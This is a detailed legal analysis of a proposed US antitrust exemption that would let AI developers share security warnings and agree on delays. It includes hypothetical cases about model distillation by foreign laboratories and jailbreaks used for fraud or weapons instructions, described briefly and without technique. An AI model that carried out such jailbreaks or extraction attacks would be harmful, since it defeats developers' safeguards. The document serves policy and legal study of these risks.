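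*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September whether rival laboratories could break antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The bill would protect some slowdowns, but only if the companies identified a covered risk and gave notice first. It would not protect the kind of informal understanding, reached through essays and open letters, that subscribers who sued in September allege.

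#### Whether developers could agree to cut off a copyist

The list of forbidden conduct applies only to the first protection. Two developers that agreed to refuse service to a Chinese laboratory could therefore seek the second protection by describing their agreement as a limit on the "use" of their models and notifying the Justice Department. A plaintiff would argue that the second protection covers limits on what a model does or when it becomes available, not decisions about which customers may buy it.

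The wording supports the developers, but the sponsors may not have intended this result. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal and doesn't distinguish between the two protections.

### What the companies would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence. A company would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. It would have to prove this for delays as well as for sharing.

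The bill's requirement of an "exclusive" purpose still allows "not more than an insubstantial part" of an action to have other purposes. If Alder sends Birch a ten-page report on a state laboratory's copying, one sentence about lost sales is probably insubstantial, but Alder loses the exemption if half the report discusses how to win the customers back.

A single message can also serve two purposes. *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) concerned a tax exemption for organizations that operate exclusively for purposes such as education. The Supreme Court held that one substantial purpose of another kind defeated the exemption. A court that followed this approach would ask how much Alder's commercial motives mattered, even if the message contained nothing commercial. Alder could reply that stopping a hostile state from distilling its model is the protected purpose, whoever profits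 from it. That reply would be less convincing for an agreed delay that also suited a developer whose next model was not ready.

#### Internal controls

A company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. The bill does not define these controls, but a sensible company would let only its security team see the information and would record who opened each file.

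If Birch's sales team used Alder's warning to approach a customer, Birch would lose the exemption. Alder would probably keep it, because this condition applies only to the recipient. In a two-way exchange, both companies are recipients, so both need controls.

#### The cost of a late defence

A court can normally dismiss a case at the start on an affirmative defence only if the complaint itself shows that the defence applies. A plaintiff can usually avoid early dismissal by alleging a commercial motive. If Alder later failed to prove the defence, it could owe treble damages.

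The bill would therefore remove less risk than the 2015 Act does for an exchange of threat indicators. Alder's lawyers could rely on both if a warning met the conditions of each.

### The government's power to seek an injunction

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop joint action that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence.

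It would also not prevent one if the Attorney General showed that their action was reasonably likely to increase covered AI security risks overall. Suppose Alder and Birch prove that they delayed two models solely to reduce the risk of a biological attack. The government might respond that the delay lets a Chinese laboratory overtake them and release a more dangerous model. A judge would then have to decide which risk was greater. Experts disagree on that question, and antitrust courts have little experience with it.

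Only the Attorney General could use this argument, and only to obtain an injunction. Customers could not use it to claim damages for a delay that met the bill's conditions, but they could still sue over any antitrust violation outside the exemption.

### How the bill compares with the 2015 Act

| Point | 2015 Act | Collaboration bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cybersecurity threats and, for sharing, security vulnerabilities | Six AI security risks, some unrelated to cybersecurity |
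| Sharing | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Any information relating to a covered risk |
| Assistance | Antitrust exemption for help with a threat | Antitrust exemption for help with a covered risk |
| Agreed delays | No protection | Exemption after written notice |
| Purpose | A cybersecurity purpose, which need not be the only one | Good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Antitrust suits over sharing | Exemption, and courts must promptly dismiss the suit | Exemption that the company must prove |
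| Privacy, negligence and defamation suits | Courts must dismiss those over protected sharing | No protection |
| Contract suits | Doubtful, because the Act does not supersede contracts | No protection |
| Authority to share despite other laws | Yes | No |
| Personal information | Company must remove what it knows is unrelated to a threat | No rule |
| Recipient's duties | Keep outsiders from obtaining the information and obey the sender's restrictions | Limit other uses inside the company |
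| Exchanges named as unprotected | Price or cost information, customer lists, future competitive planning | Price or cost information |
| Special rule on injunctions | No | Yes, including when joint action would increase overall risk |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | None |

The differences on privacy and contracts matter most when a warning identifies people. Suppose Alder sends Birch a customer's prompts because they suggest he is designing a biological weapon. The bill would protect both companies from an antitrust claim, but not from the customer's claim that Alder disclosed his messages unlawfully or broke a promise of confidentiality. Alder would need an exception in the relevant privacy statute or in its contract with him. It could share its own test results much more safely, because they contain no customer data.

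The bill borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state laws only to the extent that they are consistent with federal law. The bill adds that state laws count as consistent unless they conflict with federal law. This seems intended to stop plaintiffs from avoiding the exemption by suing under a state statute with slightly different wording. If the 2015 Act lapsed, a court would probably still apply the borrowed definitions, since Congress would have adopted their wording in the new law.

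### Four test cases

The results below are probable readings of the bill. In the first three cases, the copyist asks Alder's model two million questions and trains a competing model on the answers.

| Case | Main difficulty | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory controlled by the state | Proving control | Within the bill |
| A private Chinese company with no proven state direction | Finding another link to a covered risk | Uncertain |
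| An American rival | No covered nation | Usually outside the bill |
| A jailbreak used for ordinary fraud | No covered consequence | Usually outside the bill |

#### A state-controlled Chinese laboratory

Risk (A) applies if the laboratory's copying poses a significant threat to national security. Alder could show this fairly easily if the laboratory supplied the Chinese military or asked mainly about breaking into computers. According to Just Security, an American model's safeguards do not reliably carry over to a copy, and anyone who downloads an openly released copy can cheaply train away its refusals. Alder's argument is weaker if the laboratory copied only an ability to write advertisements.

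But Alder may not have to show a significant threat, because (F) requires only that its model be vulnerable to unauthorised access by an entity that a covered nation controls. The definition of such access includes systematic querying to distil a model.

The national-security test in (A) still has a purpose on this reading of (F), though a plaintiff could argue otherwise. This is because (A) also covers AI that a hostile state builds without using anybody else's model. If the laboratory trained a model entirely on its own data, developers could rely on (A) only if the model posed a significant threat.

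#### A private Chinese company

This case may be the most important because the laboratories named in Anthropic's February disclosure, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, are at least formally private companies. Schiff's one-page summary cites what Anthropic disclosed as the problem the bill would solve.

Risk (A) requires a covered nation to own, control or direct the copyist. A state fund with a tiny stake and a seat on the board might control the company in practice, but Alder is unlikely to know enough to prove it. Alder could point out that Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, but the power to give orders does not prove that the government gave any. In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress defined a "foreign entity of concern" to include companies "subject to the jurisdiction or direction" of a covered nation's government. The collaboration bill does not mention jurisdiction,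 which suggests a narrower meaning.

Alder could then rely on (F), which also covers unauthorised access "for the benefit of" a covered nation. That argument is strong if the company sells its models to the Chinese military. But if Alder argues only that every successful Chinese company benefits China, the words about ownership and control become almost meaningless.

The national-security test could also decide the result. Under (F), Alder could argue that the copying creates a substantial risk of a consequence in (A), that the Chinese state will deploy the abilities in a way that significantly threatens the United States. Alder could argue this even if the state had not directed the copying. It would need evidence about what the model could do and who might use it. A model good at finding software flaws would probably meet the test, but a cheap customer-service model would not.

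Developers seldom know who is behind a campaign when they first detect it. The bill's permitted purposes include identifying and investigating a covered risk, so if false accounts and network addresses suggested a state laboratory, Alder could argue that it contacted Birch to find out who was responsible. It is less clear whether Alder would keep the exemption if the copyist turned out to be independent. The bill requires the company to prove its purpose and good faith, but it also requires the information to relate to a covered risk. A court should probably accept a reasonable mistake, because otherwise developers would have to finish an investigation before asking each other for help with it.

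#### An American rival

If a company in Texas copies Alder's model to sell a cheaper one, the case normally involves no covered nation and no covered risk. The copying may be unauthorised access, but commercial loss is not one of the listed consequences.

The result could change if the copy created another danger. For example, if the Texan company planned to release a copy that could help people make biological weapons, Alder could warn Birch under (B) or (F). The warning should describe the weapons risk and leave out Alder's complaints about lost customers.

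Alder might also have learned a new method for extracting a model's reasoning, one that a Chinese state laboratory could use. The bill covers potential risks, so Alder could share the method to protect against that laboratory, but it would have more trouble explaining why Birch needed the Texan company's name. If the method defeats a control that hides the model's reasoning, the 2015 Act probably protects sharing it anyway.

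#### A jailbreak used for ordinary fraud

Suppose a scammer jailbreaks a model to write affectionate messages to lonely pensioners, then asks them for money. The jailbreak is probably unauthorised use of the model, but it does not help anyone build a weapon, threaten critical infrastructure or serve a covered nation.

A developer could still argue that a jailbreak falls under (D), since it reduces the developer's control over what the model does. But if every jailbreak qualified, the word "substantially" would add very little. The developer can also still monitor the model, block the prompt and close the account. The argument is stronger for a technique that disables nearly all of a model's safeguards.

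As under the 2015 Act, whether the bill protects sharing a jailbreak may depend on what else the jailbreak can do. If the same wording also gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, developers can exchange it under (B). If it works only for scams, probably neither the Act nor the bill protects a warning about it.

### How the wording developed

The Just Security article is by the people who developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute in 2025. On 18 June 2026, Latta offered similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) already listed six risks and included two protections and an affirmative defence, but the later bill differs in several ways.

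| Point | Latta's June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by a hostile state | Risk (A)'s counterpart does not mention distillation | Mentions distillation |
| Systematic querying | Must be "unauthorized" | An example of unauthorised access |
| Critical infrastructure | Includes effects on national economic security | Omits economic security |
| Self-improvement | Must create a "reasonable risk" of harm | Must create a "substantial risk" |
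| Delays | Protects exchanging information or assistance to coordinate them | Protects coordinating and agreeing to them |
| Notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the antitrust division |
| Exclusive purpose | Depends on how the information is used | Depends on the purpose of the action |
| Losing the exemption | Either agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | Companies fail to prove the defence, or, for an injunction, the Attorney General proves that overall risk would increase |

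Latta's June text might have protected a discussion about delaying a model without clearly protecting the delay itself. It would also have let an agency remove the exemption on its own, so companies could not have relied on it with much confidence. The July bill leaves these questions to the courts.

On 13 July Schiff and Banks submitted an intermediate version of the bill as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) no longer required notice to the FTC, but it did not yet include distillation in the risk from hostile states or expressly protect agreements. Across the three versions, the sponsors moved towards stronger protection for joint delays and narrowed some of the risks covered.

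### The sponsors' case

The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against China. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, calls it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" and argues that no comparable law lets developers coordinate against AI risks. That is true of biological risks and agreed delays, but the claim is too broad because the 2015 Act probably covers stolen weights, malicious code and many other attacks on models.

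*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the bill as tracking the 2015 Act. The bill borrows that law's antitrust exemption, but not its bar on lawsuits or its override of other laws. The press release also describes the second protection as covering the deployment of "high-risk AI models", although the bill has no such limit and also covers development and training. The one-page summary overstates the notice requirement by saying that companies must notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action. The bill requires notice only for delays and other limits on AI, so developers could share a warning at once.

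Google was the only large AI developer on the bill's list of endorsers, which also included the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center, several technology trade associations, and groups that campaign on AI safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill would remove the antitrust excuse, but lawyers could still raise concerns about privacy and contracts.

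Whitesides and Harrigan, who cosponsored the collaboration bill, also sponsored the October bill on distillation standards. One of that bill's sponsors told CyberScoop that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

### Where the bill stands

The House and Senate versions each went to their chamber's Judiciary Committee, according to the bill trackers FastDemocracy (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026) and wtfvote.us (*A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Neither committee appears to have acted on its version since.

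The exemption could instead be included in a larger bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Such a provision becomes law only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

Passing the bill became politically harder in the autumn, when AI companies sought a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the collaboration bill by then, on its own or as part of another bill, the sponsors will have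 to reintroduce it.

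## Whether an exemption is needed, and what it could be misused for

Supporters of the collaboration bill say developers will not share enough about AI security risks until Congress protects them. Opponents reply that the law already allows honest security work, and that companies would use an exemption to avoid competing. Since September 2026 the public argument has mostly been about whether companies may agree to slow down AI development, so several of the best-known objections to an exemption have little to do with warnings about attacks.

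### The case for a statute

Schnabel and Crane, who wrote the Just Security article and developed an earlier proposal for a similar law, make the fullest argument for the bill. It has four steps:

1. In-house lawyers who worry about antitrust law keep engineers from contacting their counterparts at other developers.
2. Guidance from the federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.
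3. Asking the agencies to review a plan in advance often takes months.
4. Developers therefore need a statute.

### Whether lawyers block useful contact

Legal review can prevent companies from sharing information even when no lawyer forbids it. An engineer who finds a new jailbreak may not ask for permission to call a rival's security team if the legal review takes a long time. Just Security argues that such reviews deter busy researchers, and that the problem is worse at start-ups, which have fewer lawyers.

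The article quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that without "some sort of guidance or safe harbor", cautious legal teams at the leading companies were unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees. The institute was predicting from outside the companies, not reporting what their lawyers did. It also treated guidance as a possible solution, so its analysis supports the first step of the argument better than the last.

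Most of the other evidence comes from the developers and from Meserole, who directs their industry body. They know what their lawyers tell them, but they would benefit from an exemption whether or not they needed it. A company that doesn't want to help a competitor can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

In the best-known example, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals, and those reasons would remain even if Congress passed an exemption.

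Events in September 2026 suggest that antitrust law deters engineers more than executives. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the day before that the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. An engineer with a jailbreak to report cannot accept a legal risk on the company's behalf, as an executive can, and warnings about attacks mostly depend on engineers.

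In its comments to the antitrust agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics argued that the harm appears in "collaborations that never occur". That is plausible, but such harm is hard to measure because nobody records the exchanges that engineers decide against, and companies keep legal advice confidential. A developer could still tell Congress how many exchanges its lawyers had refused or delayed in a year, without describing any of them, but none appears to have published such a figure. Antitrust worries probably slow some exchanges, but the evidence does not show how many, or whether those worries are the main obstacle.

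### What guidance and review letters could achieve

The second step is legally correct, but a private plaintiff would still have trouble winning an antitrust case over a purely technical warning. Under *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), plaintiffs must show harm from reduced competition, not merely harm from a company's conduct. A customer whose account Birch closes after a warning from Alder has lost a service, but he has not suffered from reduced competition if other developers still compete to serve him. Neither Just Security nor Felstead cites an antitrust suit over an exchange of security warnings.

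The delay in the third step matters because developers of closed models have only a short lead over open-weight models. Just Security cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated that this lead in cyber capabilities was 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If developers wanted to cooperate to protect that lead, a slow review could last for most of it.

But the agencies can work faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In early April the Justice Department cleared a plan by medical suppliers to get protective equipment to hospitals. The Frontier Model Forum could ask for a review letter that covers whole classes of information, such as the wording of jailbreaks, and its members could then send individual warnings without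 asking again.

Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as they did with the collaboration guidelines in 2024. A company that spent a year building an exchange around official guidance could lose that support after an election.

Hardly anyone opposes new guidance, but there is disagreement over whether Congress should go further. CEI, a free-market research group, asked the agencies for guidance on AI safety and security, and Just Security calls guidance a good first step. An article in ProMarket takes the agencies' 2026 inquiry as a sign that they have some sympathy for industry cooperation, and argues that consulting them would help keep that cooperation good for competition.

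### Research ventures and the 2015 Act

Miller, of the law firm V&E, identifies four existing paths for AI safety coordination, which he says offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Developers can already use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research.

Suppose Alder and Birch sign an agreement to build a shared set of prompts for testing their models' safeguards. They have 90 days after signing to notify the Justice Department and the FTC, so they can start work immediately. The government publishes the names of the participants and the general aim of the project, but not the prompts. Giving notice entitles the companies to the statute's limit on damages, and a plaintiff who brought a frivolous case might have to pay their legal fees. Felstead notes that the statute covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

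Just Security objects that the notice procedure will generally be unavailable because formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving work. This is a good objection when two companies that have never worked together need to discuss an attack that afternoon, but it is weaker for the Forum's members, who spent a year negotiating a written agreement. The bigger limitation is that much of what the members need to share, such as a warning that lists ten suspicious accounts, isn't research, although a court might well accept a joint test set as research.

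The 2015 Act already provides an exemption for most warnings. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that its wording could also cover research shared between AI laboratories, though he thinks Congress should add an express provision on AI. The best argument against a new exemption is that Congress could instead renew the 2015 Act and clarify its definitions, which would protect most warnings about attacks without creating any new right to agree on delays. The Act would still not cover findings about biological weapons and other dangers that involve no attack on a computer.

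Supporters can answer that a company needs more than a good chance of winning in court. When Alder warns Birch, most of the benefit goes to Birch, while Alder takes on a legal risk it could avoid by staying silent. Even a small risk may outweigh the little that Alder gains. A law could make Alder more willing to warn Birch by ending unfounded suits early, which the 2015 Act does more reliably than the collaboration bill would.

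The same calculation suggests that an exemption would not be enough by itself. If Alder gains little from helping Birch, it may stay silent even without legal risk. Developers have a reason to share mainly when they expect useful warnings in return, and a statute cannot create that expectation.

### What the Chamber's experts were answering

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its November panel of experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate "the rollout of new capabilities", not about companies that warn each other of attacks. Opponents of an exemption can cite the panel, which mostly preferred guidance, but an expert could oppose an exemption for such agreements and still support one for warnings about attacks. The Chamber itself supported an exemption for such warnings when it backed the 2015 Act.

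Some of the experts' reasons apply to both. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend guidance. The 2015 Act partly supports this concern, since lawyers now have to fit jailbreaks into definitions written for network attacks. But because agencies can change guidance so easily, it may not reassure a company that relies on it.

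One expert thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI in advance, arguing that the developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first.

### The companies' request for a slowdown exemption

The political objections grew much louder after 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. Huamani reports that Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

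Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. They were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. His suspicion is reasonable, because either could reduce the competition they face. But Ferguson voted against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he does not object to all cooperation between competitors.

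President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate. Huamani reports that Hawley feared they would collude and stifle competition. His refusal is broad enough to cover an exemption for sharing warnings, though he was speaking during a debate about much more ambitious cooperation.

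The companies took their request to both Congress and federal regulators. The administration dismissed it in October as "moat-digging" (as reported by Law360), meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. In March a senior White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, had said that concentration in AI did not seem to be a problem, because at least five laboratories kept overtaking each other (as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). The two statements are consistent, because if constant overtaking keeps the market healthy, an agreement to slow down threatens it.

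The moat argument is incomplete, however, because if four leading companies slow down alone, their competitors can catch up. A slowdown protects the leaders only if it also binds their competitors, or if the money they save by racing less is worth more than the lead they lose. The argument is therefore strongest when the companies also help write rules that newcomers must follow.

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure AI safety talks, so they object more to the exemption than to companies discussing safety.

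### Why an agreed slowdown is harder to defend

The companies' best reply is that none of them can usefully slow down alone, because a developer that stops may let a less careful one take the lead. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points to a 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others would follow if it did.

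This is why the companies want an agreement, but it also makes the agreement legally dangerous. To be effective, a pause needs firm commitments, checks that everyone has stopped and consequences for anyone who has not. A price-fixing cartel needs the same features, and Felstead observes that they would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

He compares several versions of a scheme in which developers test their models and pause when one shows a dangerous ability. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low. If they sign an agreement to pause together, a court might hold it illegal per se as a limit on output. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

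The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that it ordinarily condemns output limits per se, but it judged the college sports rules in that case under the rule of reason because teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since they already sell their models without agreeing on a pace.

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every developer to stop at defined levels of danger. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. A law would also address part of Ferguson's complaint, because elected officials would set the limit instead of the companies. Felstead thinks such a law is the cleanest solution but is unlikely to pass soon.

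### Which objections also apply to warnings

| Objection | Agreement to slow development | Sharing threat data |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get new products later | Applies directly | Hardly applies, because a warning delays nothing |
| Leaders shut out competitors | Applies if newcomers must follow the same limits | Applies if members keep warnings from smaller companies or treat a cheap rival as an attacker |
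| Companies learn each other's plans | Almost unavoidable | Applies if a warning describes an unreleased model |
| Safety is a pretext | Hard to disprove, because racing less also saves money | Easier to check, because an expert can test whether a jailbreak works |
| Customers lose privacy | Hardly applies | Applies when a warning identifies accounts |

Warnings about distillation are the easiest to misuse against a competitor. Suppose Alder and Birch are the two largest suppliers of AI models, and a start-up buys access to Alder's model to compare it with its own product. Alder notices thousands of systematic questions and tells Birch that the start-up is copying models. If Birch then closes the start-up's account, the two suppliers have cut off a small competitor, and both can say they acted for security reasons.

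Just Security argues that the collaboration bill's safeguards, such as the requirement that collaboration serve only security purposes, make abuse highly unlikely. Those safeguards would help in a lawsuit, but a start-up cannot sue over a confidential warning it never hears about. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring participants to keep copies of their warnings for inspectors and publish yearly totals. Supporters could fairly reply that too much paperwork would discourage the engineers the bill is meant to help.

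The collaboration bill protects information sharing in one paragraph and agreed delays in another, so Congress could pass the first without the second. That would meet most of Ferguson's and the administration's objections, but developers who want more time to test dangerous models would lose the part of the bill that helps them most.

### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow down. The subscribers, whom Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places in Florida and California, seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

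Their complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. Stan reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The subscribers also argue that by raising the need for a waiver, the companies showed they knew coordination was legally risky, and that by going ahead anyway they showed intent. Under a doctrine dating from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), companies generally cannot be liable under antitrust law for asking the government to change the law. The subscribers say they do not object to such requests. But if a court accepts the request as evidence of guilt, other companies will hesitate to ask for clarity.

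The companies will probably argue that public support for an idea is not an agreement to carry it out. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may be more useful to the subscribers than the essay, depending on what that work involved. The subscribers would also have to show that they got less for their money, which means estimating how good the chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

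#### Whether either statute would cover the alleged conduct

The 2015 Act almost certainly would not cover a slowdown, which is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure. The companies could argue that it counts as "assistance" in preventing cybersecurity threats because slower progress gives hackers weaker tools. But a company that holds back its own model isn't helping anyone deal with a particular threat, and the Act does not protect exchanges about future competitive planning.

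The collaboration bill comes closer to protecting what the companies did. Had it been law in September, its protection for information might have applied to some of the earlier talks, if the companies exchanged information about a covered risk such as losing control of a model. Protection for the slowdown itself would have required written notice, and the companies' public statements did not meet that requirement.

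The companies might still have had time to comply. The U.S. Senate text requires notice before companies begin "the proposed coordinated delay or limitation", but does not clearly require it before they agree to one. Four companies that reached an understanding on Saturday could perhaps have notified the department on Monday, as long as none had yet slowed down. They would have had to name a specific risk and the scope of the limit, which is much more than a general promise to pace development. They would also have had to prove that security was their only purpose, and the subscribers could have cited the money saved by slower development as evidence of another.

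Passing the bill now would probably not end the lawsuit, because the bill has no provision on past conduct and courts presume that new laws do not apply retroactively.

The suit could also affect companies that only want to share warnings. If it survives an early motion to dismiss, the subscribers can ask for messages between the four companies, and a judge might let them see security exchanges that show how often the companies were in contact. The 2015 Act bars lawsuits over shared indicators, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using a warning as evidence in a lawsuit about something else. Security teams should therefore keep their warnings separate from any discussion of release dates.

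### EPIC's objection to limiting liability

Privacy groups worry less about cartels than about people losing the ability to hold companies responsible. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this argument on 13 November 2026 against a different Senate proposal, the Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act, published by Senator Mark Warner's office. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC objects that the proposal would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, calls this dangerous when AI is finding security flaws at an alarming rate.

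The general argument for liability is that a company that expects to pay for a breach has a reason to prevent one. This is a strong objection to a law that excuses poor security, but it does not apply in the same way to the 2015 Act, which protects warnings. If intruders steal customer data from Alder because Alder ignored a known flaw, the Act bars a suit over Alder's decision to tell Birch how the intruders got in, but it does not stop the customers from suing over the flaw.

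Defenders of liability could answer that sharing can cause harm too. If Alder wrongly lists a customer as an attacker but follows the Act's conditions, the customer cannot sue Alder for negligence or defamation over the warning. The collaboration bill would still allow those claims, because it exempts companies only from antitrust law. On this point, privacy groups have less reason to oppose the bill than to oppose renewing the Act.

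Both laws would also prevent state attorneys general from using their own antitrust statutes against protected sharing. Supporters need that provision because a warning that was lawful under federal law but risky under state law would still require legal review. But states can also act when federal agencies choose not to, so the case for overriding them depends on keeping the protected conduct narrow.
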